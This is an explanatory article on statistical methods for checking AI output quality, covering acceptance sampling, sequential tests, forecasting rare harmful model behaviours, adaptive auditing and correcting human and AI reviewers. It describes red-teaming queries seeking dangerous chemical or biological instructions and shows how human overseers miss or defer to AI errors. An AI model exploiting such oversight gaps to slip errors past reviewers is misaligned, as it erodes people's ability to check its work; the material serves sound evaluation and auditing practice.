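Each time both systems' error rates halve, the number of checks needed to tell them apart roughly doubles. With only 200 checks per system, the system with a 2% error rate would show fewer errors than the one with a 1% rate about 15% of the time, and the same number about 12% of the time.

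The company can save a lot of reading by giving both models the same complaints. Only complaints that exactly one model gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose 0.8% of complaints are so confusing that both models fail on them. The new model then fails alone on 0.2% of complaints and the current one on 1.2%. Detecting the difference takes about 1,100 complaints instead of 2,300 per model, and the reviewer reads each complaint only once. If the two models' errors are unrelated, using the same complaints reduces the number needed per model by almost nothing.

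Paired results need their own interval for the difference. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method. In Arawjo's later simulations, Bonett and Price's adjusted version of the textbook formula performed better in the worst cases, produced fewer false differences and ran much faster. Arawjo also points out that checking whether two separate intervals overlap doesn't show which system is better.

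### Rare and severe errors

Some errors are so serious that even one in a thousand is too many. The cost rule set a limit of 0.01% for summaries that leave out an injury, and showing that a model meets this limit would take about 30,000 checks with no errors. A limit of one in a million would take about three million. At $4 each, those checks would cost $12 million, and a single error would mean starting again with a larger sample.

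Even if the estimate only has to cover this batch of 5,000, the finite population correction doesn't help much. The employee would have to read 4,750 summaries and find no errors to be 95% confident that none in the batch are wrong.

A clean sample of a given size also provides less evidence about the error rate as errors become rarer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how far a clean run of 520 test prompts should shift someone's belief between two possible error rates. The run favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3, which is hardly any evidence.

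This is a serious problem for companies whose models answer billions of queries, because a failure that never occurs in testing may still happen every day in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures from a small test. Their method uses the fact that a model can give different answers to the same query, so that a query which produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. It has four steps:

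1. For each test query, estimate the probability of the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many answers or from the probabilities that the model assigns to a specific harmful text.
2. Keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
3. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such queries are. In a test of 1,000 queries, the worst one stands for one query in 1,000, the second worst for two in 1,000, and so on.
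4. Fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to rarer queries, such as the worst in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern.

They tested this on queries that tried to get dangerous chemical or biological instructions from 2024 Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to succeed. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten,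 or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

The forecasts rely on future queries resembling the test queries, which they may not if attackers change their approach or customers find new uses for a model. The forecasts also depend on ten points from one test set, and on the line staying straight beyond those points. Jones and colleagues tested predictions for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they started with. They expect the method to work for billions of queries but couldn't check this.

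Later work tries to make such estimates more efficient or more reliable. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also applies extreme value theory, to estimate the chance that at least one future query will be riskier than a chosen level. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that deliberately searching for failures shows how a model can fail but not how often it will, and that OpenAI's replays of old conversations lose precision when the behaviour is rare enough. Its method searches for extreme cases while tracking how likely they are among ordinary prompts. The paper uses it to estimate how often 12 models consume extreme amounts of computing resources.

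Another approach breaks a rare event into several more common ones. If one query in 100 gets a model part of the way to a failure, one in 100 of those gets it further, and one in 100 of those makes it fail, the overall failure rate is one in a million, although no step is rarer than one in 100. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses such a method. It also proposes a way to score estimates that still works when an estimate is zero, and that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

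None of this helps much with the complaint summaries. Many different summaries could leave out an injury, so the company couldn't look up the probability of that error as it could for a specific text. It would have to generate many summaries of each complaint and have someone mark them all. For 1,000 complaints with 100 summaries each, that would be 100,000 summaries. Even if each took only a tenth of the usual time because the reviewer already knew the complaint, the work would cost $40,000, twice the $20,000 it would cost to check every summary in the batch.

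## Accepting or rejecting a batch, and checking over time

With *acceptance sampling*, the company writes down a rule for its 5,000 summaries before anyone starts reading: check *n* of them, and pass the batch if no more than *c* are wrong.

### Choosing the sample size and the error limit

The company first picks a good error rate, at which a batch should nearly always pass, and a bad one, at which it should nearly always fail. Here the good rate is 0.5% and the bad rate is the 2% break-even limit. The company then decides how often it can tolerate each kind of wrong decision. The *producer's risk* is the chance of rejecting a batch at the good rate, and the *consumer's risk* is the chance of passing one at the bad rate. The usual choices are 5% and 10%, according to FAO's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, which covers food inspection. Truong, Miranda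 and Kissling (2026), in *AccSamplingDesign*, a paper on software for designing such plans, write the goal as two conditions. With these numbers, they are:

- chance of passing at 0.5% ≥ 95%
- chance of passing at 2% ≤ 10%

If a batch of *N* outputs contains *D* wrong ones, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains exactly *i* of them is

C(D, i) × C(N − D, n − i) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Adding up the results for *i* from 0 to *c* gives the chance that the batch passes.

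Klie and colleagues describe a simple search for the smallest plan. Starting with *c* = 0, find the largest sample that meets the first condition and the smallest that meets the second. If the first number is at least as big as the second, a plan exists. Otherwise, raise *c* by one and try again. For the 5,000 summaries, the search goes like this:

| Errors allowed (*c*) | Largest sample that passes 0.5% at least 95% of the time | Smallest sample that passes 2% at most 10% of the time |
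|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 113 |
| 1 | 72 | 191 |
| 2 | 168 | 261 |
| 3 | 283 | 327 |
| 4 | 412 | 390 |

The company should therefore check 390 summaries and pass the batch if it finds four or fewer errors. In a spreadsheet, HYPGEOM.DIST(4, 390, 100, 5000, TRUE) gives the chance of passing a batch with 100 wrong summaries, which is just under 10%. For a very large batch, the smallest plan requires 462 checks and allows up to five errors.

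The chance of passing at each true error rate is called the plan's *operating characteristic*. The table compares this plan with an informal rule that passes the batch whenever a sample of 200 has an error rate below 2%, which means up to three errors:

| True error rate | Wrong summaries among 5,000 | Passes with 390 checked, up to 4 errors | Passes with 200 checked, up to 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
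| 0.5% | 25 | 96% | 98% |
| 1% | 50 | 65% | 86% |
| 1.5% | 75 | 29% | 65% |
| 2% | 100 | 10% | 43% |
| 3% | 150 | 0.7% | 14% |

The informal rule passes 43% of batches with an error rate at the 2% limit. The designed plan is much stricter, but it also rejects about a third of batches with a 1% error rate. If the company expects rates around 1%, it should use 1% as the good rate and check a larger sample.

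Bringing the good and bad rates closer together requires many more checks. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives an example with a batch of 500, a good rate of 5%, and risks of 5% and 20%. Lowering the bad rate from 15% to 8% raises the number of checks from 51 to 226, nearly half the batch. Reducing a risk can require a smaller increase. To pass a 2% batch only 5% of the time, the company would need 509 checks instead of 390.

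### What a passed batch proves

A consumer's risk of 10% means that a batch with a 2% error rate has a 10% chance of passing. The chance that a passed batch has a 2% error rate also depends on how common bad batches are, so a pass doesn't make a batch "90% certain to be good".

Suppose every batch has an error rate of either 0.5% (good) or 2% (bad). If the two kinds are equally common, about 91% of the batches that pass are good. If nine in ten batches are bad, only about 52% of those that pass are good. If all the batches are bad, one in ten will still pass.

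Klie and colleagues make this mistake when they write that the chance that an accepted batch's true error rate is below the good rate equals the consumer's risk. FAO explains that traditional definitions of risk assume a known level of quality, while others need a prior distribution, such as one based on past inspections.

FAO also warns that a supplier and a buyer can get different results when they test the same batch with the same plan. If the batch has a 50% chance of passing each test, there is a 25% chance that it will pass the supplier's and then fail the buyer's. To avoid this, a vendor of AI summaries needs to use a stricter plan than the buyer's or produce better summaries.

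Using several plans on one batch also makes a good batch more likely to fail. If the company has separate plans for minor, major and critical errors, each with a producer's risk of 5%, a batch at the good rate for all three could fail about 14% of the time. FAO suggests lowering the producer's risk in each plan to compensate.

### Looking repeatedly and stopping early

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the results didn't influence when the reading stopped. The previous section listed four samples that would each pass a batch under the 2% limit, from no errors in 149 outputs to three in 386. A manager who keeps reading until the results match any one of them has four chances to pass the batch. If a very large batch has a true error rate of 2%, each of the four samples used alone would pass it about 5% of the time, but this manager would pass it about 11% of the time.

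The risk grows with each look. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who checks an ordinary test after every observation, and is willing to continue indefinitely, is certain to get the desired result eventually.

*Double sampling* allows a second sample when the first doesn't settle the decision, and the calculated risks account for both. For a batch of 1,000, *Attribute Sampling Plans* compares a single sample of 134, which may contain up to three errors, with a double plan that starts with 88. Under the double plan, the batch passes if the first sample has at most one error and fails if it has four or more. If it has two or three, the inspector checks another 88 and passes the batch if the two samples contain no more than four errors in total. Both plans pass about 8% of batches with an error rate of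 5%. At an error rate of 1%, the double plan needs only about 106 checks on average, and at most 176.

Abraham Wald's sequential test, from the 1940s, allows a look after every output. It keeps a running score of how much better the bad rate explains the results than the good rate. For the complaint summaries:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each wrong summary, multiply the score by 2%/0.5%, or 4.
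3. After each correct summary, multiply it by 98%/99.5%, or about 0.985.
4. Reject the batch if the score reaches 18, which is (1 − 0.10)/0.05. Accept it if the score falls to 0.105, which is 0.10/(1 − 0.05).

These limits keep the two risks close to 5% and 10% however often the company checks the score. If there are no errors, the batch passes after 149 summaries, and each error adds about 92 to the number needed to pass. A third error within the first 86 summaries fails the batch. If the employee found the third error later than that, the score after 200 summaries is about 3.2, so the test hasn't reached a decision. The batch will pass if the employee finds no more errors by summary 425, and fail if two more turn up by summary 271.

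If the true rate is 0.5% or 2%, the test takes roughly 250 checks on average, compared with 462 for the single-sample plan. It takes longer if the rate is in between. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping the test if it reaches the size of the single-sample plan and using that plan's error limit to decide.

### How much inspection these plans save

Klie and colleagues' figure of up to 50% fewer checks than with confidence intervals comes from calculations for batches of 1,000 labelled examples. In those calculations, the capped sequential plan usually needed the fewest checks.

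They then ran 1,000 simulations of each plan on two datasets in which other researchers had already counted the errors. In CoNLL 2003, a collection of sentences with names marked in them, 6.42% of the sentences contained an error. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled by sentiment, the rate was 2.01%. The strict plans used good and bad rates of 1% and 3%, with risks of 1% and 10%. The relaxed plans used 2% and 5%, with risks of 5% and 20%. The table gives the average number of checks:

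| Method | CoNLL, strict | IMDB, strict | CoNLL, relaxed | IMDB, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 585 | 682 | 278 | 305 |
| Double sample, stopping once failure is certain | 361 | 683 | 185 | 348 |
| Sequential, capped | 92 | 462 | 98 | 155 |
| Confidence interval | 803 | 992 | 288 | 260 |

Sequential testing saves the most checks when a batch is clearly good or clearly bad. CoNLL's error rate was more than twice the strict plan's bad rate, so 92 checks were usually enough, and nearly all the samples led to rejection. IMDB's error rate was between the plan's good and bad rates. It took 462 checks, and some simulations accepted it while others rejected it.

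The reduction of up to 50% in checks, compared with confidence intervals, depends on the precision the researchers asked for, which was one percentage point either way in the strict setting and two in the relaxed one. Under the relaxed settings, estimating IMDB's error rate took fewer checks than the single-sample plan. A company can also use the interval to estimate roughly how many errors remain, which it needs to know to estimate their cost.

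### Choosing what to check next

The plans so far need random samples, but people who test AI systems often follow their suspicions. Someone who finds two errors in refund complaints, for example, will want to read more refund complaints. Results gathered this way can't give the overall error rate, but Zhou and colleagues show that these results can reveal whether the system falls below a required accuracy on any sizeable group of inputs.

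Their method treats the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the required accuracy is 83%. The auditor starts with $1 and, before each check, picks a group and bets that the system's accuracy on that group is only 63%. A wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.18, and a correct one multiplies it by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76. If every group meets the 83% requirement, no way of choosing groups makes the bets profitable on average, so the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20.

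The auditor can therefore use everything learned so far to choose the next group, and can stop at any time. Reaching $20 is evidence, at the usual 5% level, that a weak group exists. With these bets, four errors in a row would be enough to reach it. This version is the simplest and is closely related to Wald's test. Zhou and colleagues' most successful version adjusts the size of the bet as results come in, and allows for the time the auditor needs to learn where the errors are.

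They tried the method on an AI system that extracts social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from hospital notes. People had already labeled 81 notes for each of 28 categories, giving 2,268 comparisons. The system matched the human labels 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% for identifying high-priority patients to 100% for the date of last drug use. Agreement was below the required 83% in 11 categories.

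The automated auditor had no access to the results by category. It began with 20 random comparisons, then used a small neural network to predict where the system would do badly. Over 40 audits, it learned to concentrate on the weak categories, with a correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor checked it. The most successful version found the weakness more often and with fewer checks than every other method except an auditor that was told in advance which categories were weak.

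The paper's best case of about 20 observations comes from a different experiment, in which Zhou and colleagues assigned error rates to science exam questions and gave one auditor perfect knowledge of where the failures were. That auditor needed 15 to 25 observations, but a real auditor has to use some checks to find the weak group.

Weaknesses are also harder to detect when errors are rare. In the earlier example, long complaints had an error rate of 3.5%, against a limit of 2%. Even an auditor who checked only long complaints and bet optimally would need more than 600 checks on average to show that the rate was over the limit.

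Passing such an audit proves less than failing it. Zhou and colleagues use a second test to check the auditor's claim that its strategy will find a weak group within a set number of checks (40 in the hospital experiment). They prove that no valid test can usefully reject this claim before the auditor has used up those checks. The system passes if the groups the auditor picks after that still do well, but this shows only that this auditor's strategy isn't finding a weak group. In the simulations, auditors with a strategy fixed in advance often passed systems that had a serious weakness.

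A pass is evidence that no weak group exists only if the auditor's strategy is sure to find any such group eventually, and only as the number of checks grows without limit. Even then, it doesn't cover groups smaller than the chosen minimum size, which was 5% of inputs in these experiments.

### A series of batches

If a company receives a new batch every month, it can use the earlier results to decide how strictly to check the next one. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the third edition of the standard ISO 2859-1, has normal, tightened and reduced levels of inspection for this purpose. *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives the plans for batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items and an acceptance quality limit (AQL) of 1.5%, based on the previous edition. The pass rates below assume a process with a steady error rate:

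| Inspection | Checked | Errors allowed | Passes at 1.5% | Passes at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 125 | 5 | 99% | 40% |
| Tightened | 125 | 3 | 88% | 12% |
| Reduced | 50 | 3 | 99% | 76% |

Since an AQL isn't a threshold for each batch, the normal plan can pass a sample in which 4% of the items are wrong. Most of the buyer's protection comes from switching between the plans. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, the rules are:

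- Move from normal to tightened inspection when two batches out of five or fewer in a row fail.
- Return to normal after five passes in a row.
- Stop accepting batches by sampling if five fail under tightened inspection.
- Move from normal to reduced inspection after a long run of comfortable passes, usually at least ten, and return to normal as soon as one batch fails.

The 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1 adds a procedure for skipping inspection of randomly chosen batches when a supplier has a consistently good record. It also replaces the printed operating characteristic curves with instructions for calculating them. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) reported in April that ISO's editors had introduced several errors into the text, so users should look for corrections.

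Skipping batches seems risky for AI output, because a supplier can change the model without the buyer noticing. ISO intends the standard for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process, and tells users to treat different processes separately. A new model or prompt is arguably a new process, in which case the buyer should return to normal inspection and build a new record.

These plans are a poor choice for a one-off batch, because there is no later batch on which to tighten the inspection. FAO lists a plan from the standard with a good rate of 1.5%, which allows up to two errors in 50 checks. When 10.3% of the items in a batch are wrong, this plan still passes the batch one time in ten. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), a companion standard for isolated batches, starts from the bad rate instead. The plan of 390 checks serves the same purpose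 for the company's 5,000 summaries.

### A continuous stream

Some AI output arrives one item at a time and never forms a batch. In 1943, Harold Dodge published a plan for this situation on production lines, which *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes:

1. Check every item until a set number in a row are correct.
2. Then check only a fraction of the items.
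3. After finding an error, go back to checking every item.

Suppose the company requires 55 correct summaries in a row, then checks a random one in ten, and corrects every error it finds. If *p* is the model's error rate, *i* is the required run and *f* is the fraction checked, the long-run share of summaries that the company checks is

F = f / [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i]

and the error rate after corrections is p × (1 − F).

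| Model's error rate | Share of summaries checked | Error rate after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 13% | 0.44% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.84% |
| 2% | 25% | 1.50% |
| 4% | 51% | 1.95% |
| 10% | 97% | 0.27% |

The long-run average error rate after corrections never exceeds about 1.96%, however bad the model is, because more errors lead to more checking. This maximum is called the *average outgoing quality limit*, and some stretches of output will exceed it.

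Correcting rejected batches has a similar effect. If the company reads every summary in each batch that fails the 390-check plan and corrects the errors, the average error rate across all its batches stays below about 0.6%. But at a true error rate of 1%, it would have to read about 2,000 of every 5,000 summaries.

Dodge's limit assumes that the process is in *statistical control*. Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define this as every item having the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit without this assumption, but the limit is different.

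The new limit can be much higher. If a model made no errors while the company checked everything, and only errors once the company checked one in ten, an average of nine wrong summaries would get through before a check found one. Then 55 correct ones would follow. Nine of every 65 summaries, or 14%, would be wrong. Real models are unlikely to be this extreme, but a faulty update can cause a burst of errors just after the company has relaxed its checks.

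The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error in the summaries they read. If reviewers miss a third of the errors, a model with a 10% error rate leaves about 4.5% of summaries wrong after corrections, instead of 0.27%.

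## Mistakes made by the checkers, human and AI

The sample sizes and acceptance plans described so far mostly assume that the reviewer marks every output correctly. Real reviewers miss some errors, which makes a batch look better than it is, and flag some correct outputs, which makes it look worse. If the company knows how often its reviewer makes each kind of mistake, it can adjust the error count to account for them.

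### Correcting the count

Let *p* again be the true error rate. If a reviewer flags a share *s* of the wrong outputs, called the catch rate, and a share *f* of the correct ones, called the false alarm rate, then

observed rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60% of the wrong outputs and mistakenly flags 1% of the correct ones. Caught errors make up 0.6 × 5% = 3% of all outputs and false alarms make up 0.01 × 95% = 0.95%, so the reviewer reports an error rate of 3.95%.

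Solving the equation for *p* gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which dates from 1978 and is best known from medical testing:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (3.95% − 1%) / (60% − 1%) gives back the true 5%. The same reviewer would distort other error rates differently:

| True error rate | Share flagged | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.59% | 38% |
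| 2% | 2.18% | 55% |
| 5% | 3.95% | 76% |
| 10% | 6.90% | 87% |

This reviewer's two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true error rate is about 2.4%. The reviewer counts too many errors when the true rate is lower and too few when it is higher.

When errors are rare, the corrected error rate depends heavily on the false alarm rate. The employee flagged 3 of the 200 complaint summaries. With a catch rate of 60% and no false alarms, the corrected error rate is 2.5%, which is over the company's limit. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it is 0.85%. False alarms are easy to remove, because someone can recheck the three flagged summaries in a few minutes. The corrected rate is then the observed rate divided by *s*. Missed errors are harder to find, because they are among the 197 summaries that the employee passed.

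The catch rate also affects what a clean sample shows. If the reviewer finds no errors in 59 outputs, the company can rule out an error rate of 5% only if the reviewer would have noticed every error. With a catch rate of 60% and no false alarms, 5% is the limit on the rate of *noticed* errors, and the true rate could be as high as about 8%. To rule out a true rate of 2%, the company would need 249 clean outputs instead of 149. For the employee's sample, the one-sided upper limit rises from 3.8% to about 6.4%.

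These limits are calculated as if the catch rate were known. In practice the company has to measure it, and it can change depending on the work being checked.

### Attention when errors are rare

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*, and it worries them because targets are rare in some important jobs. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put the prevalence of targets well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

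*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the percentage in advance. The majority vote of seven students missed even more. A majority vote helps only if the typical reviewer is more likely to be right than wrong. If three reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of catching an error, at least two will catch it only 35% of the time. At least one will catch it 78% of the time, so it is better to recheck anything that any reviewer flags.

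An employee who reads summaries with an error rate of 1.5% will see about 66 correct ones for every wrong one, so errors are much rarer than in that experiment. But comparing a summary with a complaint is slower and more deliberate than judging a picture of a cell.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in only 28 of these 71 tasks (39%). When they missed it, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, so asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor way to find careless checks.

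Time spent was more informative about whether participants dealt with the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the code. In other tasks, the defect made the checks fail visibly. Participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after such a failure, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The samples are small, but they suggest that the extra care after a failure may not last long.

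AI reviewers can also adjust their effort to the error rate they expect. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written financial briefs with planted errors and could look up the original figures. It looked up more figures when the researchers truthfully told it that the error rate was higher.

### Deference to the AI

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion may adopt it. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a factual answer was correct. They took the most common answer from three people as the committee's answer, and compared committees working alone with committees given one of two kinds of AI help.

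In one, Claude Sonnet suggested up to three answers with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| AI help | Overall accuracy, without and with help | Accuracy where the AI was wrong, without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested answers | 62.5%, 61.7% | 36.7%, 20.6% |
| Partly completed tasks | 62.5%, 64.5% | 36.2%, 21.8% |

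Overall accuracy barely changed because the committees with help did better where the AI was right, by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points, which offset their worse results where it was wrong. A spot-check is meant to find the AI's errors, so those worse results matter more than the gains. A company that measured only overall accuracy would not notice the problem.

Giving people several suggestions did little to protect them from the model's mistakes. In two of the eight datasets, when the model's top answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who picked a suggestion picked the right one only 11% of the time in one and 16% in the other. The suggestions appeared in random order, and people couldn't see which one the model ranked highest.

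Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. They also chose tasks on which AI models scored below 70%, to leave room for both people and models to make mistakes. The accuracy figures therefore don't apply to complaint summaries, which are probably much easier to judge.

Evidence from radiology makes a causal link more plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers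 made up the suggestions and the errors were unusually frequent, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.

This is another reason for the employee to read each complaint and note the main facts before opening the summary. If the company also has an AI judge, the employee shouldn't see its marks until after making a decision. Shi and colleagues think it is worth testing both this order and help that shows evidence without a verdict.

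### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure a catch rate is to plant known errors in some outputs, mix these with the rest and count how many the reviewer finds. If the company plants 20 errors and the employee finds 12, the catch rate is 60%. With only 20 planted errors, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 39% to 78%, so the 1.5% error rate the employee measured could correspond to a true rate from 1.9% to 3.9%, even before allowing for sampling error. If the employee finds 60 of 100, the interval is 50% to 69%. The company has to leave planted errors out of the measured error rate and remove them before anyone uses the summaries.

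When a checker is tested with planted errors, the share it catches depends on how hard the errors are to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first set was so easy that the models found nearly everything. Litvak then made the errors harder to find, partly by deleting important information instead of inserting mistakes. After that, the best system, GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions. Litvak doesn't know how closely these errors resemble the ones in real papers.

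A catch rate is an average over different kinds of error, so it depends on the mix. Suppose the employee catches 90% of wrong refund amounts but only 30% of omissions. If the company plants equal numbers of both, it measures a catch rate of 60%. If 80% of the real errors are omissions and the rest are wrong amounts, the true catch rate is 42%. The company can copy the mix of errors from earlier checks, but those checks will have missed more of the errors that are hard to catch.

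A catch rate of 60% may be optimistic. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether omissions or false statements.

Planted errors can also improve the checking they are meant to measure. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the pictures. Adding pictures with a known T, and showing the students afterwards where it was, helped them find more of the other Ts. When students had to look for either a T or an O, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the added pictures. A company that plants only wrong refund amounts may therefore help its employee spot wrong amounts but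 not missing injuries.

Epping and colleagues found something similar on a working platform for labelling medical images. In the real work, 20% of the cells were cancerous. Workers missed fewer of these when 50% of the test images mixed into that work showed cancerous cells than when 20% did.

A catch rate measured with many planted errors is probably higher than the rate on an ordinary day. To avoid this gap, the company can plant only a few errors in each batch and add up the results over several months. Or it can make planted errors a permanent part of the job, as many countries do at airports, where software adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage and tells screeners when they have found one.

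### Two independent readers

If two people read the same outputs without consulting each other, the overlap between their findings gives another estimate of how many errors they missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The first reader caught 8 of the 10 errors the second reader found, which suggests that the first reader catches 80% of errors. If those 12 are 80% of all the errors, the total is 15. Together the readers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different errors, so they probably missed about one.

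In general, if the readers find *a* and *b* errors, with *c* in common, the estimated total is

a × b / c

The mathematician George Pólya suggested this formula for proofreaders in 1975, according to *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025). The method is known as *capture-recapture* because ecologists also use it to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

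The formula assumes that the readers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. If some errors are hard for both readers, the estimate will be too low. Suppose there are 100 errors, 50 easy and 50 hard, and each reader has a 90% chance of finding each easy one and a 10% chance of finding each hard one. Each reader finds about 45 easy errors and 5 hard ones, or 50 in total. About 41 errors are on both lists, almost all of them easy. The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61, and the readers have found 59 different errors. They would conclude that about two remain, when there are 41.

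In the extreme case, neither reader could have found the error, such as an omitted injury when neither opens the complaints, so comparing their lists can't reveal it. The same problem arose in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), which covered nine attempts by people and AI models to select relevant research papers. The researchers confirmed 316 relevant papers, including seven that only one attempt had found. But they had looked only among papers that at least one of the original screeners had selected, so the overlap couldn't show how many relevant papers the screeners had all missed.

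The estimate can also be too high. If one reader concentrates on amounts and the other on names, they will have few errors in common even if together they have found nearly everything. Small numbers also make the estimate unstable. In the first example, seven errors in common would give a total of 17, and nine would give 13. With only three errors in 200 summaries, the method is hardly usable, and planted errors are a better choice.

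### Correcting an AI judge

An AI judge could mark all 5,000 summaries at little cost, and companies are already trying this kind of check. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey of UK business leaders in which some were using one AI to check another, and 56% had made a major decision based on AI output that later proved wrong or misleading.

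An AI judge's raw error count is biased in the same way as a human reviewer's, and marking more outputs doesn't reduce the bias. The solution is to have people mark a small random sample, measure the judge's mistakes on it, and use that measurement to correct the judge's count for the rest.

Suppose a later batch of 5,000 complaints is harder to summarize. People mark a random 500 of the summaries, and the AI judge marks all of them. On the 500, the results are:

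| | Judge flagged | Judge passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, according to people | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Correct, according to people | 9 | 441 | 450 |
| Total | 49 | 451 | 500 |

The judge also flags 495 of the other 4,500 summaries, or 11%. Its catch rate is 40/50, or 80%, and its false alarm rate is 9/450, or 2%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives an error rate of (11% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or 11.5%.

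*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, doesn't use the two rates separately. It measures how far the judge's count was from the human count on the 500, and subtracts the difference from the judge's count on the rest:

p = judge's rate on the rest − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

In this case, that is 11% − (9.8% − 10%), or 11.2%. A refined version called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adds only part of the judge's information:

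p = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

If λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and if λ is 1, the result is ordinary PPI. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's marks follow the human ones. It is about 0.71 here, which gives an estimate of 10.9%.

To compare the methods' precision, let *q* be the share that the judge flags among the *n* outputs it marks alone, and let *m* be the number that people mark, of which *m*₁ are wrong and *m*₀ correct. The variances, whose square roots are the typical errors, are approximately:

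- Rogan-Gladen: [q(1 − q)/n + p²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²
- PPI: q(1 − q)/n + (variance of judge's mark minus human mark)/m

where a mark is 1 for wrong and 0 for correct. For the harder batch, without the finite population correction, the results are:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error | Human marks needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 10.0% | ±2.6 points | 500 |
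| Rogan-Gladen | 11.5% | ±2.5 points | about 560 |
| PPI | 11.2% | ±1.9 points | about 920 |
| PPI++ | 10.9% | ±1.7 points | about 1,130 |

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that if people mark a random sample, PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. They also prove that for yes-or-no marks, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any method can be in large samples.

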